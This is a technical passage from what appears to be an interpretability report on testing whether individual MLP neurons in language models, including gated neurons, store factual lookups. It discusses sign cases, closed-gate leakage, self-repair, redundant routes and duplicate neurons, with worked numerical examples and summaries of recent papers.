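The sign test can fail for a neuron whose pre-activation never becomes positive. Suppose the pre-activation is 0 for the full name, −0.75 for either name alone and −1.5 for neither. These values are linear in the names, so their excess is 0. Since none of them is positive either, the neuron would count as irrelevant by the table above. After GELU they become 0, −0.17, −0.17 and −0.10, with an excess of about 0.24, so the neuron has computed a weak conjunction without switching on. The Google DeepMind team raise this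 possibility for their own experiment, though allowing for it did not change their main result. They consider GELU close enough to ReLU to treat it as a "soft" ReLU.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to assume that a neuron is switched off when its pre-activation is negative. They selected the neurons whose pre-activation distributions deviate most from a bell curve and set only their negative pre-activations to zero, which would have no effect in a ReLU model. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required 5%. At 1%, accuracy on grammar tests dropped sharply in Llama and Mistral and less in Qwen. To get the same rise in perplexity in Llama from the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to change about 35% of them. In Pythia, intervening on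 the neurons that deviate most became more damaging during training, as those neurons developed their unusual distributions.

Most neurons seem to have little effect when their pre-activation is negative, but a few have a large effect, and there is no sure way to tell in advance which ones. With GELU, it is therefore safer to check the size of the pre-activation as well as its sign. When the pre-activation is above about 3 or below about −3, the ReLU argument holds almost exactly. Closer to zero, a researcher can compute the excess before and after the activation function instead of relying on the sign. The gated neurons in Llama, Mistral and Qwen multiply the activation by a second reading of the input, which can turn a small negative activation into a large contribution of either sign.

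## The sign test in models with gated neurons

A ReLU neuron compares the stream with one vector, its key. A gated neuron compares it with two, the gate weights $g$ and the input weights $k$, and adds

$$\mathrm{act}(g \cdot x)\,(k \cdot x)\,v$$

to the stream. The activation function acts only on the gate reading, $g \cdot x$. The input reading, $k \cdot x$, can be any positive or negative number. In the SwiGLU version act is Swish (SiLU), and in GeGLU it is GELU. The gate is open when its reading is positive and closed otherwise.

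*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls gated MLPs standard in recent open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, naming the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Mistral, Yi and OLMo models also use them. Much of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which do not have gated MLPs. Some gated models are also mixtures of experts. OLMoE, for example, has 64 gated MLPs in each layer and sends each token to eight of them, so a neuron can also be silent because the token was not sent to its MLP.

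### Four sign cases instead of two

The activation of a gated neuron is a product, so its sign depends on both readings.

| Gate reading | Input reading | What the neuron does with its value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Adds it |
| Positive | Negative | Subtracts it |
| Negative | Positive | Subtracts a small multiple |
| Negative | Negative | Adds a small multiple |

The last two cases exist because Swish, like GELU, can go below zero, and Swish's minimum is about −0.28. With ReLU in the gate, the neuron would add nothing in those cases. The multiple of the value is small only relative to the input reading. If Swish is at its minimum and the input reading is 10, the neuron still subtracts 2.8 times the value.

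One gated neuron can therefore hold two associations. Suppose the gate opens on "Tower", the input reading is positive after "Eiffel" and negative after "Blackpool", and the value raises "Paris" and lowers "Lancashire". The neuron then promotes the right place for both towers, with a positive activation for the Eiffel Tower and a negative one for Blackpool Tower. A list of its highest activations would show only the Eiffel Tower.

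The rule that an always-on neuron is linear also fails for gated neurons. Suppose a Swish gate has a reading of 5 after "Michael" and 3 after any other first name, and the input reading is 1 for "Jordan" and 0 for any other surname. The activation is 4.97 for Michael Jordan, 2.86 for Barbara Jordan, and 0 for either first name with another surname. The non-linear excess is 2.11, although the gate never closes. The neuron is linear if the gate reading is the same on every input tested. It is also nearly linear if the input reading is constant and the gate stays wide open, because Swish then returns almost exactly its input.

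### Why a value alone neither promotes nor suppresses

Reversing the signs of both $k$ and $v$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged, since $(-k \cdot x)(-v) = (k \cdot x)\,v$, so training doesn't favor either version. If $v$ gives "basketball" a high score, the neuron might still lower "basketball" every time it is active, because $k \cdot x$ might always be negative when the gate is open.

Two papers describe the same neuron, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, with opposite signs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) analyses a version in which the value points away from "again" and the largest positive activation is 5.12, on text that continues with "Meanwhile". *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) lists the value as pointing towards "again", and the most extreme negative activation as −5.12. Both descriptions are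 correct, and in both the neuron lowers the score of "again" on that text.

The sign of a value's extreme scores therefore no longer determines whether the neuron promotes or suppresses those tokens, which undermines the distinction between prediction and suppression neurons. To sort gated neurons into these groups, the 2025 study guessed each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its gate and input weights, a method it calls "not very trustworthy". Recording the activation on the inputs of interest avoids the guess, because the activation times the value's score for a token is the same for both versions of the neuron.

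### Reversing the gate leaves a product

For a ReLU neuron, a linear route can make up exactly for a reversed key. Applied to a gate, the sign identity $\mathrm{act}(z) - \mathrm{act}(-z) = z$ gives

$$\mathrm{act}(g \cdot x)(k \cdot x) = \mathrm{act}(-g \cdot x)(k \cdot x) + (g \cdot x)(k \cdot x)$$

The last term is the product of two linear readings of the residual stream $x$, so doubling $x$ quadruples it. No linear route can produce this term, because doubling $x$ would only double the route's output.

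As before, $a$ is 1 for "Michael" and $b$ is 1 for "Jordan". Let the gate reading be $2a-1$ and the input reading $2b-1$, so that each is 1 when its name is present and −1 when it is absent. With Swish, the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ fall into the four sign cases.

| Input | Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Activation with gate reversed | Product of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
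| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.27 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | −1 | −0.73 | 0.27 | −1 |
| Barbara Jordan | −1 | 1 | −0.27 | 0.73 | −1 |
| Serena Williams | −1 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 1 |

In every row, the activation is the sum of the last two columns. The product has an excess of 4 and every linear function has an excess of 0, so a linear route fails even on these four inputs. In general, if the gate reading is $pa+qb+r$ and the input reading is $sa+tb+u$, their product has an excess of $pt+qs$, because only the $ab$ term is non-linear when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1.

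However, a model could reverse the value along with the gate. The excess is then 2, as for the original neuron, and a linear route can make up the difference on these four names. This depends on the gate reading having the same size each time, because the difference is $\big(\mathrm{act}(z)+\mathrm{act}(-z)\big)$ times the input reading, where $z$ is the gate reading. The factor in brackets is 0.46 when $z$ is 1 or −1 but 1.52 when $z$ is 2 or −2. Varying the strength of the "Michael" direction would therefore distinguish the substitute from the original neuron using the outputs alone. The two ReLU circuits can't be distinguished from their outputs.

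Other ambiguities remain:

- Two gated neurons with the same value, one with weights $g$ and $k$ and the other with $-g$ and $-k$, together compute the product exactly. Other neurons in the layer can thus supply what a linear route cannot.
- If the input reading is the same on all the inputs, the gated neuron behaves like an ordinary one, and a linear route can hide a reversed gate again.
- The cancelling circuit still works. With a ReLU gate, $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a)(a-b)$ gives the right score for all four names, and the neuron adds nothing for Michael Jordan.

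### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

The gate and input weights are in the same space as the value, so one can measure the angles between them. Gerstner and Schütze did this for every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Reversing both $k$ and $v$ leaves the sign of the cosine between them unchanged but flips the sign of the cosine between $g$ and $v$, so only the first sign is meaningful. Treating a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value as alignment gives six classes. The shares below come from the paper's counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B, including variants listed separately.

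| Class | Value and input weights | Value and gate weights | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Aligned | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Not aligned | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite directions | Aligned | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite directions | Not aligned | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Not aligned | Aligned | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Not aligned | Not aligned | 54.6% |

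When its gate is open, an enrichment neuron adds more of a direction that is already in the residual stream, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. Conditional enrichment and depletion neurons do the same, but their gates respond to something else, such as whether a verb should come next. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the input reading determines how much.

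In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fall outside the orthogonal class, and over 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons. These enrichment neurons are most common in the early-middle layers, where half of all neurons write along a direction they read. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $k$ and $v$ is positive in the early layers and negative in the final layers. GPT-2 seems to have the reverse pattern, with depletion neurons mostly in earlier layers, so findings about GPT-2 may not hold for gated models.

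A neuron's class gives a first hint of whether it boosts a signal already in the stream. One enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "review" when the stream already favours "review", for example after the description of an e-book. In this report's terms, it amplifies an answer rather than looking one up. One orthogonal output neuron looks more like a memory entry. Both of its reading vectors respond to words like "here", its value promotes "there", and its largest activation is on "here or".

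But the classes can't settle whether a neuron performs a lookup, because similar directions can carry different information. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could count as enrichment. In an early layer of OLMo-7B, the study found a neuron that activates on "Thailand" and whose value is close to the embeddings of "Thailand", "Buddha" and "Buddhist". This may be a stored association, and the paper proposes that conditional enrichment neurons perform an early step in recalling facts. It leaves the ablations that could test this to later work and describes its analysis of such early neurons as mostly "quick and dirty".

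The boundary of 0.5 is also arbitrary. Vectors in OLMo-7B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 is classed as orthogonal even though its weights are much more closely related than random vectors would be. Many neurons in that class form clusters with clearly positive or negative cosines.

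### Double checking

The gate and input weights are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, but they can still respond to the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze found this in several of the neurons they examined closely, and they call it double checking.

This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be close to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If both weight vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a strong positive activation over half of the plane. With (1, 0) as the gate weights and (0, 1) as the input weights, this happens only where both coordinates are positive, a quarter of the plane, so the neuron is more selective about one concept, the direction (1, 1).

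For the athletes, this means that perpendicular weights are no evidence that a neuron combines two names. Both readings could respond to "Jordan". Then $p$ and $s$ are zero, the product has no excess, and the neuron is about equally active for Barbara Jordan. Testing near-miss inputs reveals this. Reading the vectors as words may not help much, since Avrahamy and colleagues found time expressions, negation and terms from interface programming in the gate vector of a single Gemma-2-2B neuron.

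### Looking at text for each sign case

GLUScope is an open-source tool for inspecting neurons separately in each of the four sign cases. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts from its training data, slightly more than 20 million tokens in total. For each neuron and sign case, they recorded how often the case occurred, the average and extreme values of both readings and of the activation, and the 16 texts with the most extreme values. The website shows a few selected neurons, and researchers can generate pages for others. The tool does not directly support mixture-of-experts models.

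The "again" neuron shows why this separation is useful. On 67.7% of tokens, its gate reading is positive and its input reading is negative. The strongest of these come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". The opposite signs are unexpected because, in GLUScope's version of the signs, the gate and input weights both point away from "again", which suggests that the readings would usually have the same sign. Both readings are negative on only 17.34% of tokens, and the neuron then adds "again" to the stream. On the strongest of these, "again" is often the correct next word or a plausible one, as after "once".

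Activations in this last case peak at 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes are 3.48 and −5.12. An ordinary list of top texts would have missed this case, the only one the authors could easily relate to the neuron's value. The gate is closed in this case, and a closed Swish gate multiplies the input reading by at most 0.28 in magnitude, so the input reading must have been below about −5.6 to produce the peak activation. This is one neuron, chosen because its value is readable, and the tool's evidence does not include an ablation.

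### What closed gates add up to

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured ten gated models and found that 62–83% of gates are closed at a typical token. But according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, strong activations mostly come from open gates, with input readings of either sign. A lookup that adds a lot to the answer therefore most likely uses an open gate.

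Neurons with closed gates still have a substantial combined effect. In the middle layers of the ten models, 53–91% of neurons have a value that points at least slightly along their input weights. Such a neuron adds to the direction it reads when its gate is open and subtracts a small part of that direction when its gate is closed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan calculate that the next gated MLP removes 15–46% of an average direction in this way, although it amplifies some individual directions. When they removed the closed-gate contribution from every MLP without further training, the models broke down.

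If an earlier layer has raised the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan", many closed neurons in the next layer may each lower it a little. Although a researcher could mistake them for neurons that correct the answer, the reduction seems largely indiscriminate. The next layer's MLP reduced what the previous layer had written at the same token slightly less than what that layer had written at another token. The comparison was between whole layer outputs, so it doesn't show whether a few neurons target particular features.

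The leak also complicates the classes above, because a conditional enrichment neuron with a closed gate does the opposite of what its name suggests. Gerstner and Schütze found that the more closely a neuron's value follows its input weights, the less often its gate is open. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) make the general point in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* that a gated neuron's average response can have the opposite sign from the one its weights suggest.

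### The adapted procedure

The test for a gated neuron uses the same four kinds of input as the ReLU test, but records more.

1. At the surname, record the gate reading, the input reading and the activation. In a mixture-of-experts model, also record whether the token reached this neuron's MLP.
2. Multiply the activation by the value's score for the answer. The result is the neuron's direct contribution, and it does not depend on which version of the signs the model stores.
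3. Compute the excess of the contribution and of each reading separately. As in the ReLU test, a large excess that is already in a reading points to an earlier component.
4. Compare the pattern with the table below, then ablate the neuron on the trigger inputs.

| What the measurements show | Reading |
|---|---|
| Open gate and a large positive contribution on triggers, little elsewhere | Possible lookup neuron |
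| The same gate reading on every input | Linear on these inputs |
| Similar contributions on triggers and near misses that share a name | Responds to one name |
| Little contribution on triggers, a negative one on near misses | Something else supplies the answer, and the neuron may correct errors |
| Large excess already present in a reading | Possible signal-boosting neuron |
| Closed gate on triggers, but a clear positive contribution | Possible lookup through the leak, to confirm by ablation |

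The neuron's contribution to the answer must be positive on the trigger inputs, but its activation can be negative. The contribution is positive if the activation is positive and the value promotes "basketball", or if the activation is negative and the value suppresses it.

Zero ablation works as before, but mean ablation needs extra care because positive and negative activations cancel in the average. A neuron that is at 5 on half of the inputs and −5 on the other half has a mean of 0, the same as a neuron that is never active. The mean therefore can't replace the record of individual activations. The mean absolute value can't either, because it hides that the neuron pushes the answer up on half of the inputs and down on the rest.

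## Checking whether another route already supplies the output

A neuron can pass the sign test and still make no difference to the model's answer. Suppose a neuron activates on "Michael Jordan" but not on the near misses, and raises the score of "basketball". If another route already puts "basketball" first on the same texts, the model answers correctly with or without the neuron. According to the redundancy argument, the behaviour doesn't depend on the neuron's lookup, and there was little training pressure to store the association there.

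The claim about training follows from the loss that training lowers, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's score is $-(1-p)$, so raising the score slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5 per unit when $p = 0.5$, but only 0.01 when another route has already brought $p$ to 0.99. A neuron that begins to promote the answer at that point gets a push fifty times weaker.

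Linear routes alone can also be enough for the model to answer correctly about Michael Jordan. They can't give "basketball" the exact scores 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the four full names, but the model only needs "basketball" to beat the other tokens after "Michael Jordan" and lose after the other three names. Suppose "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to "basketball" by a linear route, and the strongest other token always scores 1.5. "Basketball" then scores 2 after "Michael Jordan" and at most 1 after the other names. The comparison between tokens provides the threshold, so the model needs no neuron. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes the same method for deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 counts against "true".

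The redundancy argument is weakened by the fact that networks contain duplicates and backups, so a model that still gives the right output without a neuron may normally use it. The argument about training is also weaker than it looks, because the loss can keep falling after the right answer becomes the top prediction. In the linear example, "basketball" beats its rival by 0.5, which gives it a probability of only 0.62 even if no other token competes. Adding a neuron that raises this probability would still reduce the loss. The neuron may also have developed before the other route.

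### Removing the neuron, the route and both

Suppose the model answers "basketball" whenever that token's score is at least 1. Three circuits all give it a score of 2 after "Michael Jordan":

- In the shared circuit, a neuron adds 1 and a direct route adds 1.
- In the idle circuit, the direct route adds 2 and the neuron adds nothing.
- In the backed-up circuit, the neuron and the direct route each add 1, and a later component adds 1 only if the neuron's contribution is missing.

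| What the experimenter removes | Shared circuit | Idle circuit | Backed-up circuit | Backed-up circuit, later component held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The neuron | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The direct route | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the neuron leaves the answer correct in every circuit, so accuracy can't distinguish them. The score falls from 2 to 1 in the shared circuit but stays at 2 in the idle circuit. It also stays at 2 in the backed-up circuit, because the later component makes up the difference. If that component is held at its ordinary output of 0, the score falls there too.

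Removing the direct route as well shows what the neuron can do without it. In the shared circuit, the answer is then right with the neuron (score 1) and wrong without it (score 0). In the idle circuit, the score is 0 either way. In the backed-up circuit, the answer stays right even with both removed, so an experimenter who leaves the later component free to compensate might conclude that neither matters.

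Removing the neuron can raise the loss without changing accuracy. If the strongest other token scores 0.9, removing the neuron from the shared circuit lowers the probability of "basketball" from 0.75 to 0.52 and raises the loss from 0.29 to 0.64, but "basketball" is still the top prediction.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the ways components combine into three kinds of gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. On this scheme, the shared circuit is an ADDER when the experimenter measures the score and an OR when they measure accuracy.

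Chen and colleagues show that the result also depends on which run the experimenter starts from. *Noising* ablates components in the ordinary run. Ablating one component at a time finds every member of an AND or ADDER gate but can miss members of an OR gate. *Denoising* starts from a run on an altered input and restores a component's ordinary activation, which finds members of OR and ADDER gates but can miss members of an AND gate. For example, one could denoise the neuron by running the model on "Serena Williams", where the score is 0, and copying in the neuron's activation from "Michael Jordan". In the shared circuit, the score rises to 1, which is enough for the answer. In the idle circuit, it stays at 0. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on language models, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates joined paths with different, necessary functions.

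### The procedure

The test for redundancy has to use the trigger inputs, because the neuron is supposed to supply the output on those inputs. The test has four steps.

1. Record how much each component adds to the answer's score, including the embedding, each attention head and each neuron. Any component with a large positive contribution is a possible rival.
2. Ablate the neuron, the rival, and both. Each time, measure the answer's score relative to the strongest other token, the loss, and the accuracy.
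3. Repeat the ablations with later components held at the outputs they had in the ordinary run. Hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed too.
4. Search for neurons with similar keys and values, and for neurons that are active on the same triggers. Ablate them together with the original neuron.

The rival route is hard to ablate on its own because the neuron often reads from the same components. Suppose the direct route in the shared circuit is an attention head that brings "Michael" forward and adds 1 to "basketball". The lookup neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ gets its $a$ from that head. Ablating the whole head sets $a$ to 0 and switches the neuron off, so the score falls from 2 to 0 and the neuron seems to contribute nothing of its own. An experimenter can avoid this by removing only what the head sends to the output and leaving what it sends to the neuron. *Explorations of Self-Repair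 in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) suggests this technique, called path patching, as an alternative to replacing a component's whole output.

Holding later components fixed can also hide a neuron's real effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) distinguishes a component's *total effect*, the change in the output when the rest of the model can react to the ablation, from its *direct effect*, the change when everything else is held fixed. In the paper's experiments, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. An early neuron might write "plays basketball" into the residual stream for a later head to read, and freezing that head would hide everything the neuron does. For such a neuron, it is better to freeze only the components whose contribution to the answer rises after the ablation, since these are compensating. The components whose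 contribution falls were probably relying on the neuron.

The neuron itself may also be the backup. If it comes after the rival route, it may be off in the ordinary run and switch on only when that route is removed. Removing both then does more damage than removing the rival route alone, as in the shared circuit. The neuron's activation in the ordinary run distinguishes the two cases.

The total effect is the right measure of whether the model's answer depends on this neuron. The direct effect and the neuron's activation show whether the neuron supplied part of the answer. A neuron can be a lookup neuron even if the answer doesn't depend on it, as in the backed-up circuit.

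### Later components that compensate

While studying factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues discovered how much later layers can compensate for a change to an earlier one. They used 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the model's top answer.

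In the examples in "The Hydra Effect," ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more, a response known as the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. For ablations of middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating a middle layer that directly added 1 to the score would therefore lower it by only about 0.3.

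An earlier study of GPT-2 Small found similar "backup heads" and suggested that they came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would favor spare components. But the Chinchilla model had no dropout, so models can develop backups without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would also favor spares, but they did not test this.

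Rushing and Nanda then measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens of The Pile for most models. They define *self-repair* as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Self-repair appeared in every model family tested, but it was incomplete and very noisy. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model's prediction improved. No standard correction, such as adding back 70%, can therefore turn a measured drop into the component's real contribution.

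Self-repair also includes cases where nothing has taken over the lost function. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds $x$ to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. This is $0.7x$ of self-repair by the definition, but it should not count as evidence for the redundancy argument because no second route to the answer exists.

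Normalisation can also hide a loss. If $y$ is the answer's score, $\Delta d$ the change in the ablated component's direct effect, and $s$ and $s'$ the scale of the final stream before and after the ablation, then with nothing else changing the score changes by

$$\Delta y = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)\,y + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta d$$

Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so $s/s'$ is slightly above 1 and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the score is 10, a head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, removing the head lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which hides more than a third of its contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider this only a rough guide. They also looked at the tokens where a Pythia-160M head that shows the effect well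 mattered most. With resample ablation, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens, and with zero ablation it was above 1 on all of them. A single MLP neuron usually changes the scale less than a whole head does, but freezing the scale takes no extra work.

When a head is ablated, MLP neurons can make up for part of its lost effect. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B and measured how much each of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer compensated. In over 40% of the cases they examined, the strongest compensating neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The strongest compensators often work by subtracting less than they did before the ablation. They also vary with the prompt, and for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. A list of backup neurons found with sentences about one athlete may therefore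 be wrong for another.

One explanation is that each layer refines a guess about the next token that is held in the residual stream. Later heads that can do an early head's job would then do it only if the early head is removed, because otherwise the job is already done. Rushing and Nanda report some support for this in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads began to do the main heads' job when they received the stream that the main heads normally read. But they note that some common types of head, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

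These experiments ablated heads and whole layers, so they don't show how often models compensate for the loss of one lookup neuron. That question matters more now that Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, have found that layers counteract each other even without ablation. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output points partly against the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers is typically between −0.15 and −0.3, while layers further apart don't oppose each other this way. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the pattern, so results about repair in GPT-2 may not transfer to newer models.

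To test whether a layer responds to the previous layer's output, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled that output in the next layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition to it grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer's output often pointed towards the missing one, most strongly in early layers. They caution that complete removal never occurs in normal use and that this effect may have a different cause.

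Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty strongest directions in a layer's output, which account for a little over 15% of its variance. The next layer cancelled some of these almost completely and strengthened others by about half. They found that mainly the MLPs make these corrections. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. So even if a supposed lookup neuron's value points towards "basketball", one should also check whether the next layer leaves that contribution in place.

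### Duplicate neurons

The other route can also be another neuron that does the same thing. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares models that differ only in their random starting weights and finds that 1–5% of neurons have a close counterpart in the other models. Many of these also have near-duplicates within their own model. Several may respond to the same word, and the paper reports 105 that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. If two duplicates each add 1 to the answer, removing one leaves the other's 1, as in the shared circuit.

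It is not obvious why a model would use two neurons where one with twice the effect would do. The paper considers five explanations:

- Training penalised large weights, which may have encouraged the model to spread the work.
- Training used dropout. But in these models it acted on the layer's output, not on individual neurons.
- Some duplicates may be leftovers from earlier in training.
- The neurons may share their common triggers but respond to different rare ones.
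- Each neuron may make independent errors, so that several together are more accurate than one.

The penalty on weights is a weaker explanation than it seems, at least for ReLU. A ReLU neuron's effect depends on the product of the lengths of its key and value. For a given product $q$, the penalty on their squared lengths is smallest when the lengths are equal, which makes it $2q$. Two duplicates with a product of $q/2$ each have a minimum penalty of $q$ each, so the total is the same. With GELU, which these models use, rescaling changes what a neuron computes, so the calculation holds only roughly.

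When the researchers compared weights instead of activations, they found very few literal duplicates, which they take as evidence for the last two explanations. It also means a search by weights alone can miss the neurons that matter. For example, two neurons with the keys (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) both respond when the first two coordinates are present, yet the cosine of their keys is only 0.67. It is safer to also look for neurons that are active on the same triggers and promote the same answer. In gated models, reversing both the input weights and the value changes nothing, so the search should multiply the cosine of the two neurons' input weights by the cosine of their values, which gives the same product for either choice of signs.

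The paper also reports a link between how often a neuron is on and the angle between its key and value. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, almost all neurons that are on nearly all the time have keys and values that point in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. The researchers say they don't fully understand this result.

The signs of a neuron's key and value can at least partly explain its behavior. A neuron that is almost always on is close to linear, and if its value opposes its key, it removes a fixed share of whatever it reads. Suppose the key $k$ has length 1 and the value is $-0.3k$. If an earlier component adds 1 in the direction of $k$, the neuron subtracts 0.3. Ablating the earlier component removes both the addition and the subtraction, so the measured drop along $k$ is only 0.7. An experimenter could mistake the smaller drop for the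 effect of a backup, although the neuron does the same thing on every input.

### Routes that each supply part of the answer

Chughtai and colleagues found that models often combine several partial answers. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B, and measured what each component added directly to the output scores. Some attention heads read the subject and promote facts about it, whether or not those facts answer the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still promotes "basketball". Other heads read the relation and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both. MLP layers at the last token also promote many countries, without favouring the correct one. The model outputs "Italy" because both the subject and the relation contribute to its score.

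Additive routes differ from duplicates, which Chughtai and colleagues exclude from their definition. They also differ from redundant routes, because each may be necessary. In the divisibility-by-6 example, the number 12 gets $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$. Removing either circuit lowers this to −0.5, and the model wrongly answers "false". Whether two routes that each add 1 are backups or both necessary depends only on the total required for the correct answer.

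A neuron that stores nothing about the subject can look like a lookup when another route supplies part of the output. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit of every sport when the prompt asks for one, and a head adds 1 to the logits of "basketball" and "NBA" whenever it attends to "Michael Jordan". "Basketball" gets 2, while "baseball" and "NBA" get 1 each. Ablating the neuron leaves "basketball" tied with "NBA", so the model may no longer give the right answer. But the neuron supplies only the information that the answer is a sport. Comparing "basketball" with other sports can reveal this, because the gap between "basketball" and "baseball" is 1 with or without the neuron, so the neuron does not help to choose between them.

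The study used a small, hand-written set of facts and kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. It measured whole MLP layers, and only at the last token. Earlier work locates much of factual recall in MLP layers at the subject's own tokens, so the finding that MLPs don't favour the correct country applies only to the last token.

### Circuits that differ in structure and agree in function

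Automated methods for finding circuits can miss redundant routes. Many of them remove one connection at a time and keep a connection only if the output gets noticeably worse without it. On the shared circuit, such a method using accuracy as its measure discards whichever route it tests first, because the other is enough, and then keeps the remaining one. One run might return only the neuron and another only the direct route, each as the whole circuit for the task.

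In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such differences matter in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran the circuit search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

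Two circuits from separate runs on the same band shared 80% of their combined connections in the smallest model but only 39% in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was only 1 to 3 percentage points lower. When the researchers added the connections found in only one band's circuit to the connections common to all, accuracy on the other bands improved, on average, 81–97% as much as accuracy on that band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits therefore looked specialised for rare or common words but did the same job.

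A search that finds a neuron in one circuit but not in another is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms or that the neuron is idle whenever the search leaves it out. The enumeration of small networks led to the same conclusion, and here it holds for trained language models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue indicated whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the method detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits. This control is close to the distinction between a lookup and another route, because the recall rule requires stored associations.

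They also found that measured accuracy depends on exactly which connections an experimenter keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those that the search rejected. Doing so raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. As with the attention head that feeds both the neuron and the output, a test that treats a component as a single unit can leave open the route it was meant to block.

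The study provides limited evidence about lookups. Copying from a prompt requires no stored fact. The circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so two neurons in the same layer could swap roles without changing the circuit. The tests could also reliably detect a band-specific advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

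## When a lookup is spread over many neurons

The tests so far check whether a single neuron stores an association. A layer can also store associations so that each one depends on many neurons and each neuron takes part in many associations. Such a layer is a real lookup table because it returns a stored answer for each stored input. But it may contain no lookup neurons, in which case testing one neuron at a time would miss it.

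### The cost of one neuron per fact

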